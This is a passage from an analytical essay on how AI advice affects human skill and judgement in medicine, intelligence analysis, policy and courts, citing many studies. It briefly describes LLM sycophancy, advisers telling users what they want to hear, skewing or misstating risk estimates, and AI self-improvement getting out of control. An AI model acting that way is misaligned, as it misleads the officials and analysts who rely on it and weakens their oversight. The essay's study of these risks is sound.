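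The simulated AI was always right, though, and a wrong explanation might teach people something false. Each explanation was also a single fact that almost revealed the answer, and participants took the test within minutes. Those who enjoyed mental effort learned more from explanations alone than the others did.

An explanation can also teach when it comes with the answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues explained each recommendation by comparing it with the mistake the person was most likely to make, which they predicted from other people's choices. Ordinary explanations instead list the points in favour of a recommendation.

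The 628 participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. For someone who wants to lose weight, the AI might explain that running is better than pilates because running is cardio. A similar system in a hospital might explain why the breathless man's clear X-ray fits a clot better than pneumonia. After 14 cases, participants did five more without AI.

| Help during the first 14 cases | Right afterwards, without AI |
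|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation and ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Recommendation compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| Recommendation compared with the person's own answer | 43% |
| Recommendation compared with the likely mistake | 47% |

Explanations that compared the AI's recommendation with a likely mistake taught people significantly more than ordinary explanations did. Accuracy while using the AI was about the same (56 per cent with the comparison, 58 per cent without). But the comparison did not reduce overreliance, and both groups followed the AI 58 per cent of the time when it was wrong. This may be partly because the alternative in those cases was even worse than the recommendation, so the AI's mistake looked good next to it.

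A display can therefore improve someone's skill without protecting her from the error on the screen. The extra skill might help her catch later errors, but the experiment was too short to show this. How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

### Skills that may no longer matter

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody will need it again. In Tanner's Newsweek report *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (November 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

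This is a good objection to preserving every skill that technology replaces. But the younger surgeons had exchanged one skill for another, which they practised every day, and they could often see when an operation was going badly. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may see nothing unusual until the patient gets worse. To doubt the diagnosis, she may need to be able to make one herself.

The earlier rule for joint accuracy shows how much this skill matters. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time, and the doctor overturns 2 per cent of its right answers. If she catches 40 per cent of its errors, the two together are right 92.2 per cent of the time. If her skill fades until she catches only 10 per cent, they are right 89.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than the system alone. Her check improves accuracy only if she catches more than 18 per cent of the errors.

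Once the system is right 99 per cent of the time, however, even a skilled check like hers lowers average accuracy. Checking individual answers is then a good reason to keep her in practice only if the errors she catches are much more serious than those she introduces. The hospital still needs some people who can work when the system is down or notice that it has got worse, but they may not have to include every doctor. Later sections return to the problem for intelligence analysts and for anyone overseeing a system that knows more than they do.

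### Keeping in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. A hospital could similarly switch the AI off on certain days, but this may do little good if doctors never learn what they missed. The Polish centres were already doing many of their colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell in those procedures. Days without AI may also harm patients, who lose its benefit.

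Practice on past cases avoids both problems. A doctor could diagnose 20 past cases a month without AI and then see what each patient turned out to have, with an explanation. This resembles the feedback that taught people in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, and it puts no patient at risk. Bainbridge recommended simulators for similar reasons but noted that nobody can simulate a fault they have not foreseen, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Users of the best systems may need the most training because they rarely get to practise on real failures, but their training will also look the least necessary.

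Asking people not to use AI may not be enough. In an early pilot for the programming study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25 per cent still did. AI companies now offer learning modes, which Anthropic says are designed to build understanding, but these could have the same problem because people in a hurry can turn them off.

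Exams without AI give trainees a reason to learn, but they may do more to identify people who have learned than to make anyone learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, between 2018 and 2025. The researchers link one pattern in the practice records to AI use. This pattern was associated with slower improvement for most people, but not for those on the rosters of two elite contests. The researchers interpret this as a selection effect, in which the people who qualify tend to be those who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

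Hospitals could also test whether experienced doctors are losing skill, but a short test will not detect a moderate decline. A hospital would need to test a doctor on about 290 cases before the decline and another 290 after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in her unaided accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. At 20 cases a month, each round would take more than a year. Pooling the results of 15 doctors would cut that to about a month, but the hospital would learn only that its doctors as a group were getting worse, not which doctors had declined.

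## Intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies may wait years to learn whether an assessment was right, and sometimes they never do. A hospital, by contrast, can test its doctors on past cases because it usually finds out what was wrong with each patient. A correct warning can also look like a mistake, because officials who believe it may prevent the attack it predicted. With so few known outcomes, an agency can't easily check whether an AI system is well calibrated.

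Sources may also be lying. Pneumonia does not try to look like heart failure, but a government may stage troop movements for satellites or feed a false story to an agent. Before the US invaded Iraq in 2003, virtually all its information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) uses the case to argue for better analytic tools. (IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies.)

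When several reports repeat one source's lie, they can look like independent confirmation. Suppose analysts think a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. They receive three reports, each four times as likely to appear if the claim is true. If the reports are independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If all three repeat the same informant, they count as one report, and the chance is 50 per cent. An AI assistant that searches thousands of documents might find that informant's story in thirty of them.

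In *AI and Expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as decision makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. When an analyst uses AI, the official who uses the analyst's report also relies on the AI, perhaps without knowing which parts of the report it produced.

### Standards for an assessment

US intelligence agencies have had common standards for analysis since 2007, according to *IC Analytic Standards* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The rules are in ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), and several are difficult for an AI assistant to meet.

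Analysts have to describe how credible their sources are, including their access, their motives and the possibility of deception. A link under an AI-written sentence shows where a claim appeared, but not why anyone should believe the person who made it.

Analysts must also express likelihood in fixed terms. The directive allows two sets of words, one of which is shown here.

| Term | Probability |
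|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is separate from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst may think an attack is likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one informant. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. A single figure from an AI can hide the difference, because 70 per cent may be based on ten good sources or one doubtful one.

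Reports should assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should also name indicators, which are future observations that would change the judgement.

Finally, analysts must not shape an assessment to suit a policy or an audience. LLMs' tendency to agree with users is a risk here. An analyst who mentions that the minister favours sanctions may get a case for sanctions, much as the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial tended to repeat the diagnoses physicians had given it.

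The directive does not entirely favour designs that build understanding. It tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so an assistant that lists evidence without helping anyone reach a conclusion would do only part of the job.

### AI coworkers at the CIA

In April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis described a plan to give analysts AI "coworkers". According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, these tools would help draft key judgements (a report's main conclusions), edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends. Ellis promised that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

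That is hard to reconcile with having the system draft key judgements, which are the result of the thinking. A design in which the system proposes a conclusion and the analyst accepts or edits it gives answers. Comparing an analyst's own draft with the standards is closer to building understanding, because the analyst has already worked out a position.

Ellis also said the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no humans were involved. Neither article gives the report's subject or any evidence of its quality, so this first use doesn't show how well the technology works. Ellis expects all the CIA's analytic platforms to include AI coworkers within two years, and officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

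Much of AI's appeal to intelligence agencies is speed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reports that the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster". *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, envisages collecting, analysing and distributing intelligence at the same time. Such speed would help in a crisis, but it might leave a colleague less time to ask whether a source is lying.

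In June 2026, the same journal published a warning by Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University. She argues that earlier technology mostly changed the information analysts received, while generative AI takes part in the reasoning. It can frame the question and suggest hypotheses before an analyst reaches a conclusion, which makes it a co-author. Pfaff worries that analysts will trust confident prose too much, converge on mainstream interpretations, and accept AI-written material uncritically when they are busy.

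She also expects junior analysts to have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them judgement. This may matter more than the similar problem in medicine, where young doctors eventually find out what was wrong with many of their patients. Young analysts seldom get such feedback and depend more on senior colleagues to criticize their drafts. If one AI writes the draft and another checks it, analysts may learn very little from either step.

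Pfaff makes five proposals:

- Reports should separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts.
- Agencies should require dissent, devil's advocacy and structured methods that keep people thinking.
- Analysts should use several AI models alongside human judgement, so that they do not all converge on the same answer.
- Agencies should train analysts to recognise AI's faults.
- Agencies should keep audit logs and review cases in which AI contributed to a mistake.

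These safeguards are sensible, but each has limits. A saved prompt shows what an analyst asked, but not how far the reply changed her mind. Models trained on similar text may miss the same things. Audits can only examine mistakes that somebody has discovered.

There is some evidence that training helps. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) found that a 30-minute session made analysts better at telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. The analysts' comments also became more specific, and the share of comments that mentioned oddly drawn bodies fell from 58 to 44 per cent. But spotting a fake image is easier to teach than spotting a bad argument. Planted errors still misled the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study, who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

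### A chemical attack and fifty news articles

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested what an assistant adds to such work. Their 29 participants were soldiers, mostly in their twenties, on a master's course in intelligence, so they knew the field but were not experienced analysts. They had 30 minutes to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles with conflicting accounts. Western governments blamed a Syrian air strike, while Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit a rebel gas store.

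Fourteen soldiers had an LLM-based search tool that answered questions and cited its sources, along with automatic summaries and labels for names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. The researchers scored both groups against the answers of seven experienced military analysts, who worked without AI or a time limit and took almost four hours on average.

The soldiers with AI scored significantly higher overall. The benefit was clearest on short factual questions, with answers such as "insurgents" or "between 100 and 400", and was not statistically significant on questions that required an argument. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that AI adds less as the information becomes more ambiguous. They may be right, but the AI group scored higher on 20 of the 21 questions, and a modest benefit on the harder ones could easily fail to reach significance in an experiment with 29 people.

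The soldiers with AI also gave probabilities closer to the experts', but they were no more confident in their judgements than those without it. The researchers had expected confidence to rise with the quality of the work. It may be better that it didn't, since people with half an hour to do four hours' reading should have some doubt about their conclusions.

The most worrying result came from two trick questions. When asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, the AI search named some, although there were none, because it always found a passage that seemed to fit. It failed the other trick question in the same way. An analyst often needs to know that there is no evidence for something, so a tool for this work must be able to return no results.

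Scoring against experts is reasonable when the truth is in dispute, but it measures agreement with the experts rather than accuracy. If all seven experts had believed the same false report, a soldier who recognized it as false would have lost points.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people follow wrong advice, which Nitzl and colleagues did not test. Their 9,000 participants, adults from nine countries, used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

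People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. But only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the study included very few people with expertise.

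People can die when operators rely too heavily on an automated system or reject its correct output. In 2003, faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the crews' habit of relying on its automatic settings made the problem worse. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

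Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier study.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

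The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did, and only the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust is better calibrated and suggest that their training may be the reason.

The practice scores suggest another explanation. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than chance. A person who is guessing has little reason to prefer her first guess to someone else's recommendation, but a cadet who can recognise the aircraft has good reason to keep her answer. The cadets' skill at the task may therefore have protected them as much as anything they had learned about AI.

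The researchers also chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of what they had told people about its testing. The cadets were responding to a description, and would have done the same if it had been false. That is reasonable, but it means that an agency's claims about its tools need to be true. The public also differed from the cadets in coming from nine countries and taking the test three years earlier. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

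### Weighing competing hypotheses

The structured methods Pfaff calls for have a long history at the CIA. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite explanation. The analyst lists the plausible hypotheses, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and tries to rule hypotheses out. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first, even if another has more evidence for it.

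In this invented example, a country has massed troops on a neighbour's border.

| Evidence | Exercise | Invasion | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and troops near the border | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Official announcement of an exercise | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Blood supplies sent to field hospitals | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Ultimatum to the neighbour | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
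| Intercepted message that units go home next week | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The matrix shows that the first two rows fit every hypothesis and so can't help the analyst choose, though if she believed the exercise hypothesis, she might have counted them as support for it. It also shows that if the intercepted message is a plant, nothing on the list counts against an invasion.

Counting the inconsistencies in the matrix is a crude way to finish, however, because it ignores the strength of the evidence and the starting odds. Invasion and bluff have one inconsistency each, which looks like a tie. But suppose 60 per cent of governments planning an invasion would move blood supplies, compared with 10 per cent of those bluffing, and such a message would turn up in 30 per cent of invasions and 60 per cent of bluffs. The blood supplies multiply the odds of an invasion over a bluff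 by six and the message halves them, so together they triple the odds. If bluffs are ten times as common as invasions to begin with, a bluff is still more likely, at 10 to 3.

Experiments on training analysts in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have been discouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just trained in ACH with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Analysts' probabilities for competing hypotheses often did not add up to 100 per cent. Correcting this and then averaging several analysts' estimates reduced the average error by 61 per cent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) also found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and found mixed evidence that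 ACH reduced confirmation bias.

AI could make ACH much less work. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI tools can now test alternative hypotheses "at scale", but offers no evidence that this improves judgement. If the weakness is in how ACH combines evidence, a system that fills in 500 rows will produce the same mistakes while appearing thorough. Software would probably be more useful for doing the arithmetic that helped in the 2018 experiment.

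LLMs may also help with the first step, listing the hypotheses. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM*, gave GPT-4, now an old model, ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. With no set method, it at least partly covered 10 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key, while crowd workers in an earlier study covered 4. But it picked up only 6 of the relevant facts, compared with the crowd's 17. An analyst could use such a model to suggest possibilities she had missed and then check the facts herself.

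*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines an ACH matrix with a map of each argument. An LLM breaks documents into claims, evidence, the assumptions that connect them, and objections. It can propose additions, which enter the analyst's working argument only if she accepts them. The matrix puts the evidence that best separates the hypotheses at the top. Like evaluative AI, the system shows the case for and against each option. The analyst can overrule its labels or set a piece of evidence aside to see what changes.

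In a demonstration, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Five public reports contain plenty of evidence about dependence on China and possible remedies, but almost all of it is consistent with either answer. The analyst therefore reports that the evidence doesn't settle the question and lists milestones to watch, such as new processing plants. An assistant that had to give an answer might have confidently said "unlikely" and hidden how inconclusive the evidence was.

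The researchers wrote this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show that GroundWork makes analysts more accurate. Their only test with users was a guided walkthrough with four professionals, none of them from intelligence. A lawyer pointed out that two sources can support the same claim but deserve very different weight, which a label of "supports" doesn't capture. A consultant described sorting through documents as their way of understanding them, and worried about "handing that process over". So even a system designed to build understanding can take away some of the work people do to gain it.

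### Comments on a draft

IARPA's *REASON* describes a programme that would leave that work to the analyst. Its software would comment on the evidence and reasoning in her draft, much as a grammar checker comments on the grammar. It would point to relevant evidence she had missed, including contrary evidence, and help her see which explanation had the strongest support. In the border example, it might note that an ultimatum fits a bluff as well as an invasion. *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier assistant that instead had analysts build the whole argument inside the system, from evidence to conclusion.

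An AI that comments on ordinary drafts is practical for busy analysts. In SC Magazine's *Novel AI for better intel reports under development at IARPA*, Steven Rieber, who ran REASON, says they often lack time for structured methods. The comments also can't steer an analyst's first thoughts, because they arrive after she has formed a view, but she may be reluctant to rewrite a finished argument.

IARPA announced REASON in January 2023 and planned to run it for nearly four years, with independent tests of whether it led to better reports. Its public accounts of the programme give no results, so there is still no evidence that the comments help. Rieber was optimistic but did not guarantee success.

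Such tests are difficult to design when nobody knows which reports are right. One option is to score reports against the analytic standards, which the CIA's AI coworkers would also use to check drafts. But van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questions whether different raters give similar scores on the official scale, and whether higher scores mean better analysis. Software can easily confirm that a report mentions an alternative hypothesis, but it is much harder to tell whether the analyst took it seriously. Analysts who want a good score may learn to add an alternative that nobody believes.

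### What reaches the official

Even a well-reasoned report leaves out much of the analysis behind it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the alternatives an analyst considered and the biases she weighed usually "do not travel with the document". It proposes using AI to record each step, so that the product becomes a searchable log of the analysis instead of a summary.

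A log would help a reviewer or an investigator, and would make Pfaff's audits possible. A minister with ten minutes before a meeting will still want the summary. For that reader, the report serves to give answers, and the directive allows for this by requiring a clear main message at the start. The minister can test the report mainly by questioning the analyst. The analyst can explain what would change her mind if she has worked through the alternatives, but she may only be able to repeat the report if she approved an AI's draft of it.

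Better reasoning by analysts also doesn't help if their doubts never reach policymakers. Before the Iraq War, there was evidence that the source known as Curveball was fabricating his reports, but nobody passed it on to policymakers.

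## Policy and public administration

A policymaker who hears all of an analyst's doubts still has to decide what to do. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a council should build a wall, because they can disagree about whose losses matter most. By contrast, "the country will invade" and "the patient has a clot" are true or false whatever anyone would prefer.

Medicine involves value choices too, since one patient may mind a scar and another may not. But a doctor can usually ask the patient, who will bear most of the consequences. A policy often helps some people and harms others, so there is no single person to ask.

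### Choosing between two flood defences

In a hypothetical example, a river floods a town of 3,000 homes and a poorer village of 200 homes downstream. The council can afford only one of two plans, which cost the same. A wall would protect the town but push more water towards the village. A storage basin upstream would protect both, but it would protect the town less well than the wall.

| | Yearly flood risk, town | Yearly flood risk, village | Homes flooded in an average year |
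|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 2% | 2% | 64 |
| Wall | 0.5% | 5% | 25 |
| Basin | 1% | 1% | 32 |

With the wall, an average year floods 15 homes in the town and 10 in the village. With the basin, it floods 30 and 2. The wall is better if every home counts equally. But suppose the official in charge considers a flooded village home k times as bad as a flooded town home, perhaps because fewer villagers have insurance, or because the council's own wall would have caused the flood. She should then prefer the basin if

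15 + 10k > 30 + 2k

which means that k is greater than about 1.9.

| Question | Kind of question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How often would each place flood under each plan? | Forecast | Assistant |
| How large must k be for the basin to come out ahead? | Arithmetic | Assistant |
| How much worse is it to flood a village home? | Trade-off | Official |
| Which plan should the council build? | Final choice | Official |

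An assistant can inform the trade-off by reporting what residents think or how other councils have treated similar losses, but that doesn't settle the value of k. The final choice also involves things the calculation leaves out, such as the farmland under the basin and whether the villagers would believe a promise of compensation. Pérez-Ortiz points out in *Will AI replace policymakers?* that social, political and ethical considerations are hard to turn into an equation that AI could optimise, and using a single number like k is a crude attempt to do so.

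Separating the questions also shows which forecasts need more work. If the wall raised the village's yearly risk to 8 per cent instead of 5, k would only have to exceed about 1.1, so the council should study the risk forecast closely before it decides.

An assistant that only recommends a plan can make the trade-off without anyone noticing. If a flood does £60,000 of damage to a town home and £30,000 to a cheaper village home, an assistant that compares plans by expected damage would report £1.2 million a year with the wall and £1.86 million with the basin, and recommend the wall. Both figures are correct, but measuring damage in pounds sets k at a half, because a flood does half as much damage to a village home as to a town home.

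The same problem arises with human advisers. Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, compare three rules for scientists who advise lawmakers. Scientists could say only what they are highly confident of, whatever they expect to produce the best policy, or whatever they expect to make lawmakers' beliefs most accurate. They object to the second rule because it lets scientists skew their advice to suit their own moral views, which is unfair in a democracy even when the policy is good. An AI that exaggerated the village's flood risk because its developers wanted it to protect the poor would be open to the same objection.

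They find the accuracy rule more promising but admit that it sometimes seems to require lying. If an assistant expected an official to halve any risk it reported, the rule would have the assistant report 10 per cent when its estimate was 5 per cent. An official who later discovered this would have good reason to stop using the assistant.

### How good the forecasts are

In the flood decision, an assistant designed to give answers can help most with forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean and the dollar's price in roubles. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time of the experiment in November 2023. The researchers had told one group's model to follow the methods of "superforecasters",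 people with exceptional forecasting records, and the other group's model to be overconfident and neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. A control group had a weaker model that was not supposed to give forecasts.

The table shows the average error, scaled so that answers to different questions are comparable.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
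|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both GPT-4 assistants reduced errors by about a quarter, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The superforecasting assistant did significantly better only when the researchers left out a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. They did this after seeing the results, so that result is weaker evidence.

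Surprisingly, an assistant built to give bad advice still helped. When asked directly, it predicted more than five times as many migrants as arrived, but its users did about as well on that question as the control group, so many of them probably ignored the figure. Most people, however, have little idea how many commercial flights operate on a given day, and an estimate 46 per cent too high may still be better than their own guess. The overconfident assistant's users had very small errors on the flights question.

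An official facing an unfamiliar subject might benefit in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence is harmless. Everyone had some help from AI, and the control group had a weaker model and no forecasts, so either difference could explain the gain.

Forecasting systems have since improved greatly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they led by 0.26, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). That is a statistical tie, since a gap at least that large would appear about 93 per cent of the time if the teams were equally good. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the organisers of another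 forecasting benchmark, reports a similar result.

In the summer comparison, though, a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A government that wants forecasts as good as the professionals' would have to choose bots by their track records, and would probably do best to combine several.

The Metaculus questions also had answers within months, while a flood wall lasts for decades. If the town's yearly flood risk with the wall is 0.5 per cent, the chance of 20 years without a flood is 90 per cent. If the true risk is 1 per cent, the chance is still 82 per cent. After 20 years without a flood, the council would know little more about which estimate was right. It would also never find out how well the basin would have worked.

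### Risk scores in court

Similarly, when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can know whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Many American courts nevertheless use risk scores, which estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in their research review, *Man and Machine*, that most of these scores come from fairly simple statistical formulas. For six tools used before trial, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

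A score becomes a recommendation only when someone decides how much risk is too much, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call "a normative rather than an empirical matter". Let J be the harm of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and R the harm of releasing someone who goes on to offend. Detention then does less expected harm when the risk is above

J / (J + R)

If wrongly releasing a defendant is as bad as wrongly detaining one, the risk threshold for detention is 50 per cent. If a wrong release is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. A defendant with a 35 per cent risk would go free under the first threshold and to jail under the second, even though the forecast is the same.

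Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of one such tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether to release each arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. The tool calculates three risk scores from the person's age and criminal record. A formula then combines the scores with other information, including how much misbehaviour the county is willing to tolerate, and recommends signature release or cash bail. The advice the judge receives therefore already reflects the county's value choice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier report on the trial, describes it as the first field experiment of its kind.

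A judge received a decision-support tool's output in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases without the output and about 76 per cent with it. The share of wrong decisions did not change. Because the output affected so few decisions, even good advice could have made only a small difference.

When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. Automatically following the tool's advice would have produced more errors than letting the judge decide alone, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have behaved well. The trial covered one county and one tool, so it can't show what effect a better tool would have.

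Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that suggests a better tool could help judges decide which defendants to release. Judges in that study released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. In simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. The same forecasts support either policy, so a government would still have to choose how to divide the benefit between less crime and fewer people in jail.

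Gains this large have not appeared in real courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects. They report that judges often override the scores, and they find no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were growing dependent on it.

Whether overriding the algorithm helps depends on the judge. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm. They seem to have made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly useful sign of risk.

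### Green's case against relying on a human reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. The European Union's AI Act, covered in the next section, also relies on human oversight.

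Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what human oversight policies expect of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, for example by overriding recommendations to release people, or by treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's finding that judges don't rely too much on scores is compatible with this, because reviewers who don't simply approve every output can still make bad decisions.

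A score can also change a decision maker's priorities. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk when they saw a risk score. An official with precise flood forecasts but no figures for the lost farmland might similarly pay too little attention to the farmers.

Green's more original argument is that a human reviewer can make a bad tool look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can't improve sentences without changing some of them, and there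 is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

An agency can also blame the reviewer for the system's mistakes. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said himself that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have been more careful, but the department's leaders had chosen the system.

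Green concludes that if an agency does not trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. That goes too far as a general rule. By the arithmetic given earlier, a competent human reviewer helps most when the algorithm is fairly weak, and the two together may do better than either alone. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which Green cites, reports that staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

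But his practical proposal allows for such cases. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that its form of human review works, and get public approval. To show that the review works, the agency would have to measure how many errors its reviewers fix and how many correct answers they make wrong. The Dane County trial shows that a local court can collect such evidence.

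### Getting AI advice to governments early

Chat assistants usually get much less scrutiny than risk scores before officials use them, but some researchers want governments to start using AI advice sooner. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay about using AI to improve how societies form beliefs, argues that many of the worst outcomes would be "unforced errors". Few powerful people want a catastrophe, but many may underestimate the risk of one, including the risk that AI gets out of control. Better forecasts and analysis could correct these underestimates.

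The essay gives a reason to start before the technology is fully ready. People are more willing to commit to a method of finding the truth while they still expect it to support their views. For example, a council could agree to consult a well-tested flood model before anyone knows whether the results will support building a flood wall. Once the results count against the wall, its supporters will look for reasons to reject the model.

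As conditions for the proposal, Forethought suggests that a non-partisan agency use AI for government decisions or review how others use it, and that independent evaluators publish reports on how truthful AI systems are. It also thinks opposition parties may need access to AI at about the same time as the government, so that each can check the other.

*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, an online essay, suggests that trustworthy AI advisers might warn leaders against letting AI self-improvement get out of control. It lists ways this could fail. Developers might train away a system's concerns about AI development, the system might tell its users what they want to hear, or different groups might follow different advisers. Because developers would profit from continuing development, reassurances from their own systems would count for little without outside tests.

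### The fear of unseen influence

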